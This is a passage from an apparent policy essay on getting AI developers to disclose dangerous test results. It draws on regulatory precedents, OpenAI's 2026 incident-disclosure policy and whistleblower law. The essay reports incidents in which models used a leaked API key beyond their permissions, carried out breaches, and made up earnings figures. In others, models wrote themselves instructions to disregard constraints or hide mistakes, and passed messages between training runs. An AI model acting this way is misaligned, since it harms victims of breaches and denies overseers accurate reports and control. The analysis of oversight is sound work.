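This is the earlier comparison between telling and staying silent, with the fine separated from the developer's other losses, D. With a fine of 100 and a 20% chance of discovery, the regulator can charge a developer that reports itself at most 20 − 0.8 × D. If the other losses are 10, the regulator can charge up to 12. If they are 25, even a full pardon leaves the developer indifferent between telling and staying silent. If they are 50, the regulator would have to pay the developer 20 to report.

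In the earlier example of a delayed launch, reporting a bad test cost the developer $100 million in profit. Even if California waived its maximum fine of $1 million, that developer would report only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 99%. Better detection helps more than a larger cut in the fine. If the full fine is 100 and the developer's other losses are 50, raising the chance of discovery from 20% to 60% lets the regulator fine a developer that reports itself up to 40 and still get the report.

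Wagner's *Commons Ignorance* (2004) explains why those other losses are often large. People who sue a manufacturer usually have to prove that its product hurt them, and the company's own research may be the best proof available. A company that does no research denies them that evidence. Johnson & Johnson received 150 serious complaints about tampons between 1975 and 1980, but had run no studies on whether tampons were linked to vaginal infection by the time a case came to trial. Doing little research can also hurt a company in court. Merrell Dow tested its drug Bendectin very little, which contributed to early court defeats, although later evidence suggested that the drug caused few or no birth defects.

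The discount can also be so generous that a developer has no financial reason to monitor properly. Suppose proper monitoring costs a developer 6 per test and cuts the chance of an incident from 50% to 10%. Monitoring is then worth paying for only if the developer expects each incident to cost it more than 15.

| Policy | Expected cost of an incident | Incidents in 100 tests | Incidents the regulator hears about |
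|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Self-reporters pay 19 | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Self-reporters pay 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |

A regulator that judged the policy by the number of reports would prefer the last row, where the developer has stopped monitoring and incidents are five times as common.

Kaplow and Shavell's basic result also assumes that violators know what they have done, but OpenAI had to search billions of old runs to find out what it had done. If a search costs 10 and finds one violation, a developer that would otherwise never look will search only if the charge for reporting is below 10.

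### The 1991 chemical amnesty

American chemical law has tested these ideas on a large scale. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "immediately" about information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. EPA's *Basic Information* gives the limit as 30 calendar days.

This duty is much broader than the ones that apply to AI. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that the evidence needn't be conclusive, and that a company shouldn't assess it exhaustively before reporting. The duty also covers serious toxic effects in chemicals still in research and development, even if the company believes that nobody has been exposed. Under an equivalent rule for AI, the developer of the virus model in the earlier example would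 have had to report its 1 March test by the end of that month, whereas under the state laws it could wait until late May.

By 1991 EPA had found that some companies were explaining away worrying results. They would find tumours in an animal study, weigh them against other evidence and decide there was nothing to report. Some companies in turn complained that EPA had changed its reading of the law, and that very high penalties discouraged them from going through their old files. At the time a company could owe up to $25,000 for each day of a violation, so a study that was a year late could in theory cost $9 million. EPA denied changing its interpretation, but it offered a one-time amnesty on these terms:

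- A company had three months to register and then had to search its files for studies it should have reported.
- It paid $15,000 for each late study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for each other study.
- Its total penalty could not exceed $1 million.
- A senior official had to certify the final report.
- EPA could still impose ordinary penalties for any reportable study that the company left out.

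EPA also warned companies that stayed out of the programme that it would actively pursue violations.

The first version of the agreement treated every late study as a violation of the law. A revision that April let companies pay without admitting or denying a violation (EPA, 2015). This probably mattered to companies that feared lawsuits, because an admission might have helped the people suing them. The deadline for sending in studies also moved from October 1991 to February 1992.

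The cap lowered the average penalty for companies that reported many studies. A company reached the cap with its 167th animal study. If it reported 1,000, it paid nothing for the last 833, which brought its average to $1,000 per study. Once past the cap, a company had a strong reason to report any study it was unsure about.

Companies sent in more than 10,000 late studies and reports, by the usual count. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* puts the total number of substantial-risk submissions since 1977 at over 20,000. If that total includes the ones made under the amnesty, about half of those submissions came from a single offer.

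So a discount combined with a threat can bring out a lot of information that companies had not reported. It's less clear how much of it was important, since the cap encouraged companies to send in borderline cases. We also can't tell from the number how much had been concealed and how much went unreported because companies honestly disagreed about what the law required.

Three differences limit how far this example applies to AI. The chemical studies existed on paper, while a developer's worst result may be a few lines in a log that nobody has written up. Testers can also honestly disagree about what a model could do with better tools, whereas two toxicologists can count the same tumours. Finally, chemical companies already had a legal duty to report those studies. Where no law requires AI developers to report a dangerous test result, there would be little for an amnesty to cover.

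An amnesty is also hard to repeat. If companies expect another one in five years, they may hold their bad news until then.

### DuPont and PFOA

The chemical maker DuPont had information that it did not report under the amnesty. It used PFOA, a synthetic chemical that persists in the environment, to make some Teflon products at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it learned that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and it later found the chemical in local drinking water. EPA received much of this information only in 2001, from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained company documents through a lawsuit.

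In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) called the penalty the largest it had ever obtained through its own administrative proceedings. Seven of the eight counts concerned section 8(e), and the unreported information dated from 1981 to 2004. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reported that DuPont admitted no liability. *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005) reported that, according to a DuPont spokesperson, the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from EPA.

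In 1991, DuPont could have reported the 1981 data under the amnesty for $15,000 per human study. Its penalty in 2005 averaged about $1.3 million per count. If those had been the only costs, reporting would have been the cheaper choice if DuPont had put the chance of discovery above 1.2%.

In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, also agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,550 personal injury claims over PFOA. If DuPont's managers foresaw anything like that in 1991, a discount on the fine would have made almost no difference to them. Nobody has shown that they reasoned this way, and earlier reporting might have led to less exposure and fewer claims. But the case fits the model's prediction that leniency fails when the fine is a small part of the total cost.

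Together with the projects, the penalty equaled only about three days of DuPont's profit that year, and it came 24 years after the first data. An AI developer could see the lawsuits as a reason to report early, or the small penalty as a reason to wait.

### What makes companies confess

EPA's Audit Policy, made permanent in 1995, lets a company avoid the part of the penalty that reflects how serious a violation was if the company finds the violation through its own checks, reports it within days and fixes it. EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. By April 1996, EPA had settled with 13 of the first 53 companies to come forward and had waived the entire penalty for 12 of those 13, according to EPA's *Audit Policy Update* (1996).

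*Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's study of who used this policy, found that a facility was more likely to report itself if regulators had recently inspected it or taken other enforcement action, and if it had immunity from prosecution for what it reported. Leniency and threats therefore worked together, since immunity is useful to a company only if it expects an inspection.

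Another EPA case fits this pattern. Hewlett-Packard settled a complaint about its handling of chemicals in the late 1990s by agreeing to audit its other facilities, with its total liability for the audit capped at $600,000. The audit produced nine late reports of substantial risk, each of which would have been a million-dollar case without the cap, according to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*. It also exposed many failures to notify EPA of exports, which EPA could not penalise under its existing policy. EPA changed the policy so that it could penalise such failures in future. Faced with possible penalties, the chemical industry's trade association asked for a joint programme, in which companies disclosed more than 10,000 of these violations.

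A 2011 study by Toffel and Short found that companies that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance, and that regulators inspected them less. This is decent evidence that companies don't self-report only to win leniency. But companies chose whether to report, so the ones that did may have been planning to improve anyway.

Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found less favorable evidence in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004). The violations companies reported under the Audit Policy tended to be minor compared with those EPA found itself, and often concerned paperwork. One would expect this if companies reported violations that would cost them little and kept quiet about the expensive ones.

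These findings come from factories that government inspectors visit. EPA and the states carried out 90,671 inspections in the 1995 financial year, according to EPA's *FY 1995 Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Accomplishments Report* (1996), although only about 2,400 were under the toxic substances law. AI developers face no routine inspections of this kind, so leniency would probably bring in fewer reports from them than it did from the chemical industry.

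Leniency for the company also has to cover the people who decide whether to report. Angelucci and Han note that corporate reporting schemes often protect the employees involved as well. Without that protection, a manager who expects to lose his job over a report has little reason to care that the company would get a lighter penalty.

### Pilots, airlines and limited immunity

Aviation has a reporting system built around individuals. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misreading the same instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

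The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to spread safety warnings. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to the space agency NASA, which can't punish them. NASA removes their names before it passes the information on. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can't use the reports in enforcement actions unless they concern an accident or a crime.

Someone who reports also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a licence as long as:

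- the person sent the report within ten days;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and didn't show that the person was unfit to fly;
- the FAA hadn't found another violation by that person in the previous five years.

NASA's aviation safety reporting system has received more than 2 million reports. That total shows that people trust the system, but we can't tell from it how many crashes the system prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period.

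Much of this could work for AI. A neutral recipient could collect near misses, such as a model that almost escaped a test, and warn other developers without naming the company. This would reduce the losses from reporting, which leniency on fines can't do. But removing names works for pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which one had reported. The immunity also works partly because radar or air traffic controllers may independently detect a pilot's mistake, and there is no similar check on a test result that only three researchers know about. The system also excludes deliberate conduct, so it wouldn't protect an executive who postpones a report until after a launch.

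Under a separate FAA programme for companies, an airline that discloses a violation and corrects it usually avoids a fine. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used the programme to disclose that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. The planes had made almost 60,000 flights without the checks before the airline discovered the problem, and an FAA supervisor let them make about 1,450 more afterwards. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine only in 2008, after two of its inspectors had complained to Congress, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

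Southwest's report did little good for more than a week because nobody made the airline stop. An equivalent condition for AI developers would require them to pause the dangerous activity when they report it. That condition is necessary, but it makes developers less likely to report because they would lose more by reporting.

### OpenAI's own deadlines

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI set deadlines for itself. It published a policy on how it will track, investigate and disclose misalignment, together with six new incidents, all involving unreleased models or training runs. According to Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, they included the following:

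- A relative of Astra wrote unauthorised instructions into the summaries it makes of its own earlier work. Some told it to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model looking for earnings figures searched public code for leaked API keys, which work like passwords for online services, and used one that it found. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up.
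- Models uploaded data to temporary file-hosting sites so that they could cite it as a source.
- Models passed messages between training runs.

OpenAI's decision to publish these incidents counts in its favour, because it had no obvious legal duty to do so and most of them would have been almost impossible to discover from outside. The incidents also look fairly minor next to a break-in at a government agency.

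The policy allows six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Larger investigations have no fixed limit.

The Medicare breach shows how much the deadline for publishing depends on the choice of class. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by Wednesday 12 August. Counting from then, the limit of six working days would have run out on 20 August and the limit of 12 on 28 August. OpenAI told the public on 24 September. But it was still working through an enormous set of logs and would almost certainly have called this a larger investigation, so it could have followed the policy and still published on 24 September.

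The most serious cases will usually fall into the open-ended class. If a model breaks into several organisations, OpenAI has to examine systems, contact victims and consult lawyers, whereas a made-up earnings figure leaves only a short log to check and no victims. OpenAI also decides which class a case belongs to, and it can honestly describe almost any serious incident as complicated.

There are good reasons for some of that delay. Services Australia had confirmed the vulnerability in its portal only the day before OpenAI published its six cases, so including the Medicare breach could have helped someone else exploit that vulnerability. But anyone who assumed the six cases included the worst OpenAI knew about would have been badly wrong.

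A better policy would separate the first notice from the full account. OpenAI could promise to tell the affected organisation within two days and, within 12 business days, either publish a short statement or explain to a regulator why it had to wait. It could take as long as it needed over the details. Kwon testified in October that the company had learned to report with partial information, which suggests that OpenAI now accepts this approach.

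The policy also covers only misaligned behavior. A model that answers a tester's questions about making a virus, as instructed, might have a very dangerous capability without being misaligned, so the policy may never require OpenAI to publish that result.

### What happened to OpenAI after it disclosed

A developer deciding whether to report will look at what happened to the last one that did. OpenAI's experience in 2026 looks discouraging, but how to interpret it depends on the order of events.

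| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 21 July | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, begins an industry-wide probe, according to Axios |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models carried out the Hugging Face breach |
| 3 September | The New York Times publishes new details |
| 9 September | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal write to Altman |
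| 16 September | OpenAI publishes its disclosure policy and six incidents |
| 29 September | California serves a subpoena |
| 30 September | An FTC official confirms the probe to Reuters |
| November | California sues |

If Axios is right about when the FTC probe began, OpenAI's disclosure can't have caused it, even though the probe became public ten weeks after the disclosure. The disclosure may still have affected what the FTC asked for later.

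The senators responded to OpenAI's disclosure mostly because they thought it had disclosed too little. Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote that "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted his inquiry. Reuters reported that he accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" and of being "reckless" in continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour. He asked 16 detailed questions and wanted answers and internal records by 1 October.

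Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, complained that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged and that the company had reportedly restricted an independent audit, according to his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026). He argued that this showed the need for mandatory audits. Both letters therefore punished incomplete disclosure more than disclosure itself, and a company that read them carefully would conclude that it should say more.

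OpenAI also had little choice about disclosing its link to the attack, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and investigators might well have traced it to OpenAI without the company's help. Officials had less reason to reward this confession than one about something nobody else knew.

Blumenthal also seems to have used information that OpenAI had volunteered, as California later did in its lawsuit. He wrote that Astra was harder to audit and more prone to deception than earlier models, and OpenAI had reported in its system card that Astra was harder to monitor.

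No frontier developer is publicly known to have hidden a similar breach and then been exposed, so nobody can say how much worse OpenAI would have fared if it had stayed silent.

### How large the discount should be

One side argues that punishing companies that disclose encourages the rest to stay silent, while the other argues that leniency excuses negligence. Kaplow and Shavell's result suggests that they disagree partly about a factual question, how likely outsiders were to find out anyway. The table uses a fine of 100, invented probabilities and no losses other than the fine.

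| Type of case | Chance that outsiders find out anyway | The charge for reporting must be below |
|---|---|---|
| The victim already knows about the attack | 90% | 90 |
| The victim might never notice, as with the Medicare portal | 10% | 10 |
| Three researchers know about a bad test result | 2% | 2 |

A 90% discount in the first case would excuse negligence. In the second case, the same discount would barely reduce what the developer expected to pay. A standard discount for every confession would be badly wrong in at least one of these cases.

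The charge should also rise with delay. Suppose silence has an expected cost of 20, and keeping quiet for a month saves the developer 5, perhaps because a launch goes ahead as planned. The regulator charges 10 for a prompt report and 17 for one that is a month late. Reporting at once costs 10. After the saving, waiting a month costs 12 and never reporting costs 15, so the developer reports at once. A developer that has already waited will still report, because 17 is less than 20. This example ignores the small chance that someone finds out during the month.

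A compromise that forgives the late or missing report but fully punishes the carelessness behind it can still discourage developers from reporting, because they count the penalty for carelessness among the losses that follow. It would give executives who had dismissed warnings about monitoring, as the New York Times reported of OpenAI, no credit for owning up to the consequences. Suppose the penalty for carelessness is 30, the fine for hiding the incident is 100 and the chance of discovery is 20%. Reporting then costs the developer 30 even if the lateness is forgiven, while silence costs 26 on average, which is 20% of the combined 130. If the chance of discovery is 60%, silence costs 78 on average, so the regulator can fine the developer for reporting late, punish the carelessness in full and still hear about the incident.

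When detection is poor, both sides are right, and a regulator has to give up either some reports or some deterrence. I expect this is the case for most dangerous test results today, because so few people know about them. For those results, a regulator gains more by raising the chance of discovery than by offering a larger reduction in penalties.

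## Employees who report over their managers' heads

A regulator's best chance of learning about a hidden test result is that someone who knows about it speaks up. If n people know, and each independently has a probability s of reporting it, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − s)^n

In the earlier invented example, the developer preferred to disclose the system once the chance of discovery passed 30%. When more people know about it, the chance of discovery can pass 30% even if each of them is less likely to report.

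| People who know | How likely each must be to speak for a 30% chance of discovery |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11% |
| 50 | 0.7% |
| 500 | 0.07% |

If only three testers know about a bad score and each has a 0.7% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 2%.

The formula assumes that colleagues decide separately, but each may wait for someone else to report first, or one report may encourage others. A developer that fears reports can also show its results to fewer people, which would offset some of the benefit of protecting employees who report.

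### Why someone who knows might say nothing

AI developers make their staff sign secrecy agreements, and an employee who breaks one can lose the job and face a lawsuit. Many employees also hold much of their wealth in the company's shares, or in options to buy shares at a fixed price. An employee with options to buy 10,000 shares at $50 each would gain $100,000 by using them while the shares trade at $60. If the employee's report lowered the share price by a sixth, to $50, that gain would disappear.

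Whistleblower law may not protect these employees, because most of it covers reports of lawbreaking. The developer of the virus model in the earlier example could withhold its test result for weeks without clearly breaking a law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

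AI researchers seem more outspoken than most employees. Nearly 400 OpenAI staff signed a petition in July 2026 calling for an industry-wide slowdown, according to a claim in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. But signing with hundreds of colleagues reveals no company secrets, so the petition is a poor guide to how many would report a confidential test result.

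### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

Until May 2024, OpenAI used its shares to keep former employees quiet. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that people leaving the company had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had lost confidence in how OpenAI would behave, refused to sign. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he said he gave up equity to stay free to criticise the company. He said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

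Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents containing the terms, some signed by him. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI dropped the terms and told most former employees it was releasing them from their promises. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards and seek permission before talking to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make disclosures the law allows.

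There is no evidence that OpenAI used the terms to hide a dangerous capability. But they bound former employees, who would otherwise have been freest to speak because they no longer had a job to lose. The terms also lasted until a journalist found out about them, which suggests the rule against mentioning the agreement worked fairly well.

### What exposes corporate fraud

The best evidence on what makes employees speak up comes from accounting fraud and similar cases. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traces how 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets came to light between 1996 and 2004. The paper draws its cases from shareholder lawsuits and excludes weak ones, such as suits that a court had dismissed.

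Employees exposed 17% of the corporate frauds that the companies' own management did not reveal, while auditors exposed 10% and the SEC 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties.

Cash rewards seem to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. The law matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds in the sample, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no sign that the rewards led to more baseless lawsuits.

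The comparison is observational, and few of the cases came from health care. Health care staff may simply find fraud easier to spot because it shows up in the bills. The sample also includes only frauds that were discovered, so it can't show how many employees knew of a fraud and stayed silent.

Rewards that give whistleblowers a share of recovered money would be hard to copy for a dangerous capability that has hurt nobody, because no money has been stolen. SB 53 offers no reward, and even if it paid whistleblowers 30% of its maximum fine, they would get $300,000, which is little to someone with millions of dollars in shares. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of penalties when the total exceeds $1 million, so an employee of a listed developer could earn much more by showing that the company had misled investors about a test result.

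In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) studied the opposite incentive at several hundred American companies accused of misstating their accounts. These companies granted more stock options to ordinary employees during the alleged misreporting. Among the accused companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations.

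This fits the idea that stock options discourage employees from reporting, but it doesn't prove that managers granted them for that purpose. Fast-growing companies may grant more options and also be more tempted to exaggerate their profits. AI developers also have an innocent reason to pay in shares, because they compete for scarce researchers. Whatever the reason for the grant, it could have much the same effect on an employee deciding whether to report.

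### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 tries to make reporting safer for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This would include a tester who finds that a model can help make a virus, but probably not an engineer who uses the same model to write code and sees the tester's result by chance.

A covered employee may report either of two things if she has reasonable cause to believe it, according to the text of the law on FindLaw:

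- The developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has broken SB 53's rules for frontier developers.

The first item covers dangers even when no law has been broken, so an employee can report more than the developer has to. The developer of the virus model could wait until late May to tell the state, but the tester could go to the attorney general on the day of the test. The developer might reply that an unreleased model was not yet a specific danger to anyone, but the tester would only have to show that she reasonably believed it was.

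California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a violation of state law. The employees who remain unprotected under SB 53 are therefore mainly those outside safety work who know of a danger that breaks no law.

The law also limits whom an employee can tell: the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not include journalists, outside safety groups or foreign governments. If an OpenAI security engineer had phoned Services Australia without permission in August 2026 to warn it about the Medicare breach, the engineer could not have relied on this part of the law.

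Within those limits, a developer may not retaliate. It also may not adopt any rule, policy or contract that prevents such a report, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law. A non-disparagement agreement that barred a tester from reporting to the attorney general would now be illegal, but one that barred her from talking to the press might not be.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the developer may have to pay her lawyers if she wins. She first has to show that her report contributed to the decision to punish her. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even if she hadn't reported. This is hard to prove if the company didn't write down its reasons when it fired her.

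### The internal channel to directors

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, according to the official digest of SB 53 on CalMatters. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says the developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and give its officers and directors a quarterly summary of the reports and its responses. The developer must not send the summary to any officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

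Requiring companies to give directors a quarterly summary of what employees report through a designated channel partly solves the problem of executives deciding what the board hears. If the law covered the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring, and they had used such a channel, the company would have had to give its directors a summary that quarter.

If a tester reports a result the day after the directors get their quarterly summary, the directors may not read about it for three months, and the company may have released the model by then. The developer also writes the summary. Anonymity gives little protection when only three people ran the test, since a manager who reads the report can probably guess who sent it.

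### Late changes to the bill

Winshell (2025) argued in the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who dealt with critical risks. Contractors matter in AI because outside firms such as Irregular do some of the testing.

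The Legislature makes its case for the law in the opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which describe whistleblower protections as one of the "key instruments to increase transparency". *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) presents the protections as a response to concerns that staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had raised. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but still calls it a step forward, because it protects internal reports and makes companies tell employees about their rights.

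A narrow definition that covers only safety staff is partly defensible, because they are the people most likely to understand a dangerous result. The law gives them some protection, but it gives contractors almost none.

### Europe and Congress

The European Union protects far more people, but mainly when they report a breach of EU law. Its whistleblower directive covers former staff, contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office also runs an encrypted channel for anonymous reports. An employee in California could use that channel, but would struggle to get help from a European court if her employer fired her.

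US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, notes that whistleblowers would have to act in good faith but wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken a law. The unofficial summary in congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists reinstatement and double back pay among the remedies, and says employers couldn't use contracts to make people waive their rights.

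| | Who has protection | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if it is specific and substantial and results from a catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| EU directive | Employees, former staff, contractors and others | Mostly no | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately to a specific danger | Not yet law |

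The federal bill would close the largest gaps in the other two laws. It has support from both parties, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support of it. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

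### Three researchers dismissed by OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had campaigned inside the company for more openness about safety. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that examined it.

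The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI's investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, was involved in the leak. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, the investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and the three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

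KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, sets out the reasons each of them remembers hearing:

- Balesni: he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, so the company no longer trusted him.
- Korbak: the way he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing.
- Wang: she had accessed an executive's email. She says that she still had access from earlier work, had asked the company to remove it, and reported herself after opening a sensitive message by mistake.

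OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement in which the company claimed to have found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" but did not describe it.

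That letter, which the three made public on 8 October, was addressed to OpenAI's directors and safety committees. It asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to make sure people can still monitor its models' reasoning, and to let its researchers talk openly with other safety experts. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that the letter also asked for clear rules on working with outside groups. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers said they had coordinated their outside contacts with "board members and the C-suite". OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed with the recommendations.

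It is unclear from the public evidence why OpenAI dismissed them. The company had a real leak to investigate, and self-deleting messages could have hidden one. But it had authorised Balesni to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and its spokeswoman told the Journal that it had no problem with Wang's email access itself. OpenAI may have refused to give details to protect the three researchers' privacy, or because its case against them was weak.

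California's SB 53 might not help employees who report over their managers' heads, even if their suspicions are right. They probably count as covered employees, and raising a concern with a manager or director can qualify as a protected report. But a general worry about future model designs may not count as a "specific and substantial danger", and the law doesn't protect conversations with METR or Greenblatt.

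The letter also doesn't allege that OpenAI hid a dangerous capability. The case is better evidence of what happens to employees who speak up, or at least of what their colleagues will think happens. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns. If 50 people know about a bad result and the dismissals cut each one's chance of reporting it from 0.7% to 0.35%, the chance that at least one of them reports it falls from about 30% to 16%. The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI had good reasons for them, because the remaining staff can't see those reasons.

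In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He claimed he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board.

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the latest dismissals and asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they also complained about an earlier reply from OpenAI, dated 31 August, which hadn't mentioned the warnings about monitoring.

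### Mistakes and leaks

Employees can be wrong about danger. A tester may see an alarming score without knowing that a colleague has traced it to a faulty test, and someone who already distrusts the company may assume the worst from an ambiguous result. Employees can also reveal trade secrets, deliberately or by accident. The internal design of a leading model is very valuable to rivals, so OpenAI would have had good reason to look for the source of the Astra story even if it had no dispute with its safety researchers.

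Both problems are much smaller when the report goes to an official in confidence. If checking a report costs the state $100,000 and catching a real danger early prevents $20 million of harm, checking is worthwhile even if only one report in 200 is right. A false alarm in a newspaper costs far more, because customers and investors may react before anyone has checked it. The more than two dozen people who spoke to Axios about unreleased models may have been right to worry, but a reporter can't demand the test logs needed to check their claims.

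A useful report also needn't contain many secrets. An official can investigate a claim that a model helped a tester make a virus without learning how the developer built the model. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests, and officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security before passing the reports to other parts of government. From 2027 the attorney general will publish yearly figures on the reports, but the figures must leave out trade secrets and anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, according to Counsel Stack.

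Reporting to the government fails if the official who receives the report does nothing. Under the EU directive, an employee who reports a breach of EU law and gets no proper response within three months, or six in some cases, can go public and still be protected from retaliation. SB 53 has no such provision, so it would not protect a tester in California who went to the press after the attorney general ignored her report.

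## Outside auditors and evaluators inside the company

Outside auditors are hired to report what they find, whereas an employee who reports a hidden test result may lose their job. With access to a developer's systems and records, auditors can find bad news that nobody inside the company meant to pass on, so a board or regulator doesn't have to wait for the developer to disclose it. So far, though, developers have mostly decided which outsiders get access, what they see and how much they can publish.

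### What different outsiders can see

People use the word "audit" for several quite different jobs.

| | What the outsider sees | When | Who usually pays | Who usually hears first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of procedures | Policies, records and staff | At intervals, often yearly | The company | The company's management or board |
| Evaluation of a model | The model's answers and actions in tests | Mostly before release | The developer, or a government institute | The developer |
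| Investigation after an incident | Logs, and the people involved | After something has gone wrong | No settled practice | The developer, then the public |
| Embedded evaluator | Systems and test results as staff produce them | Continuously | Depends on the scheme | Depends on the scheme |

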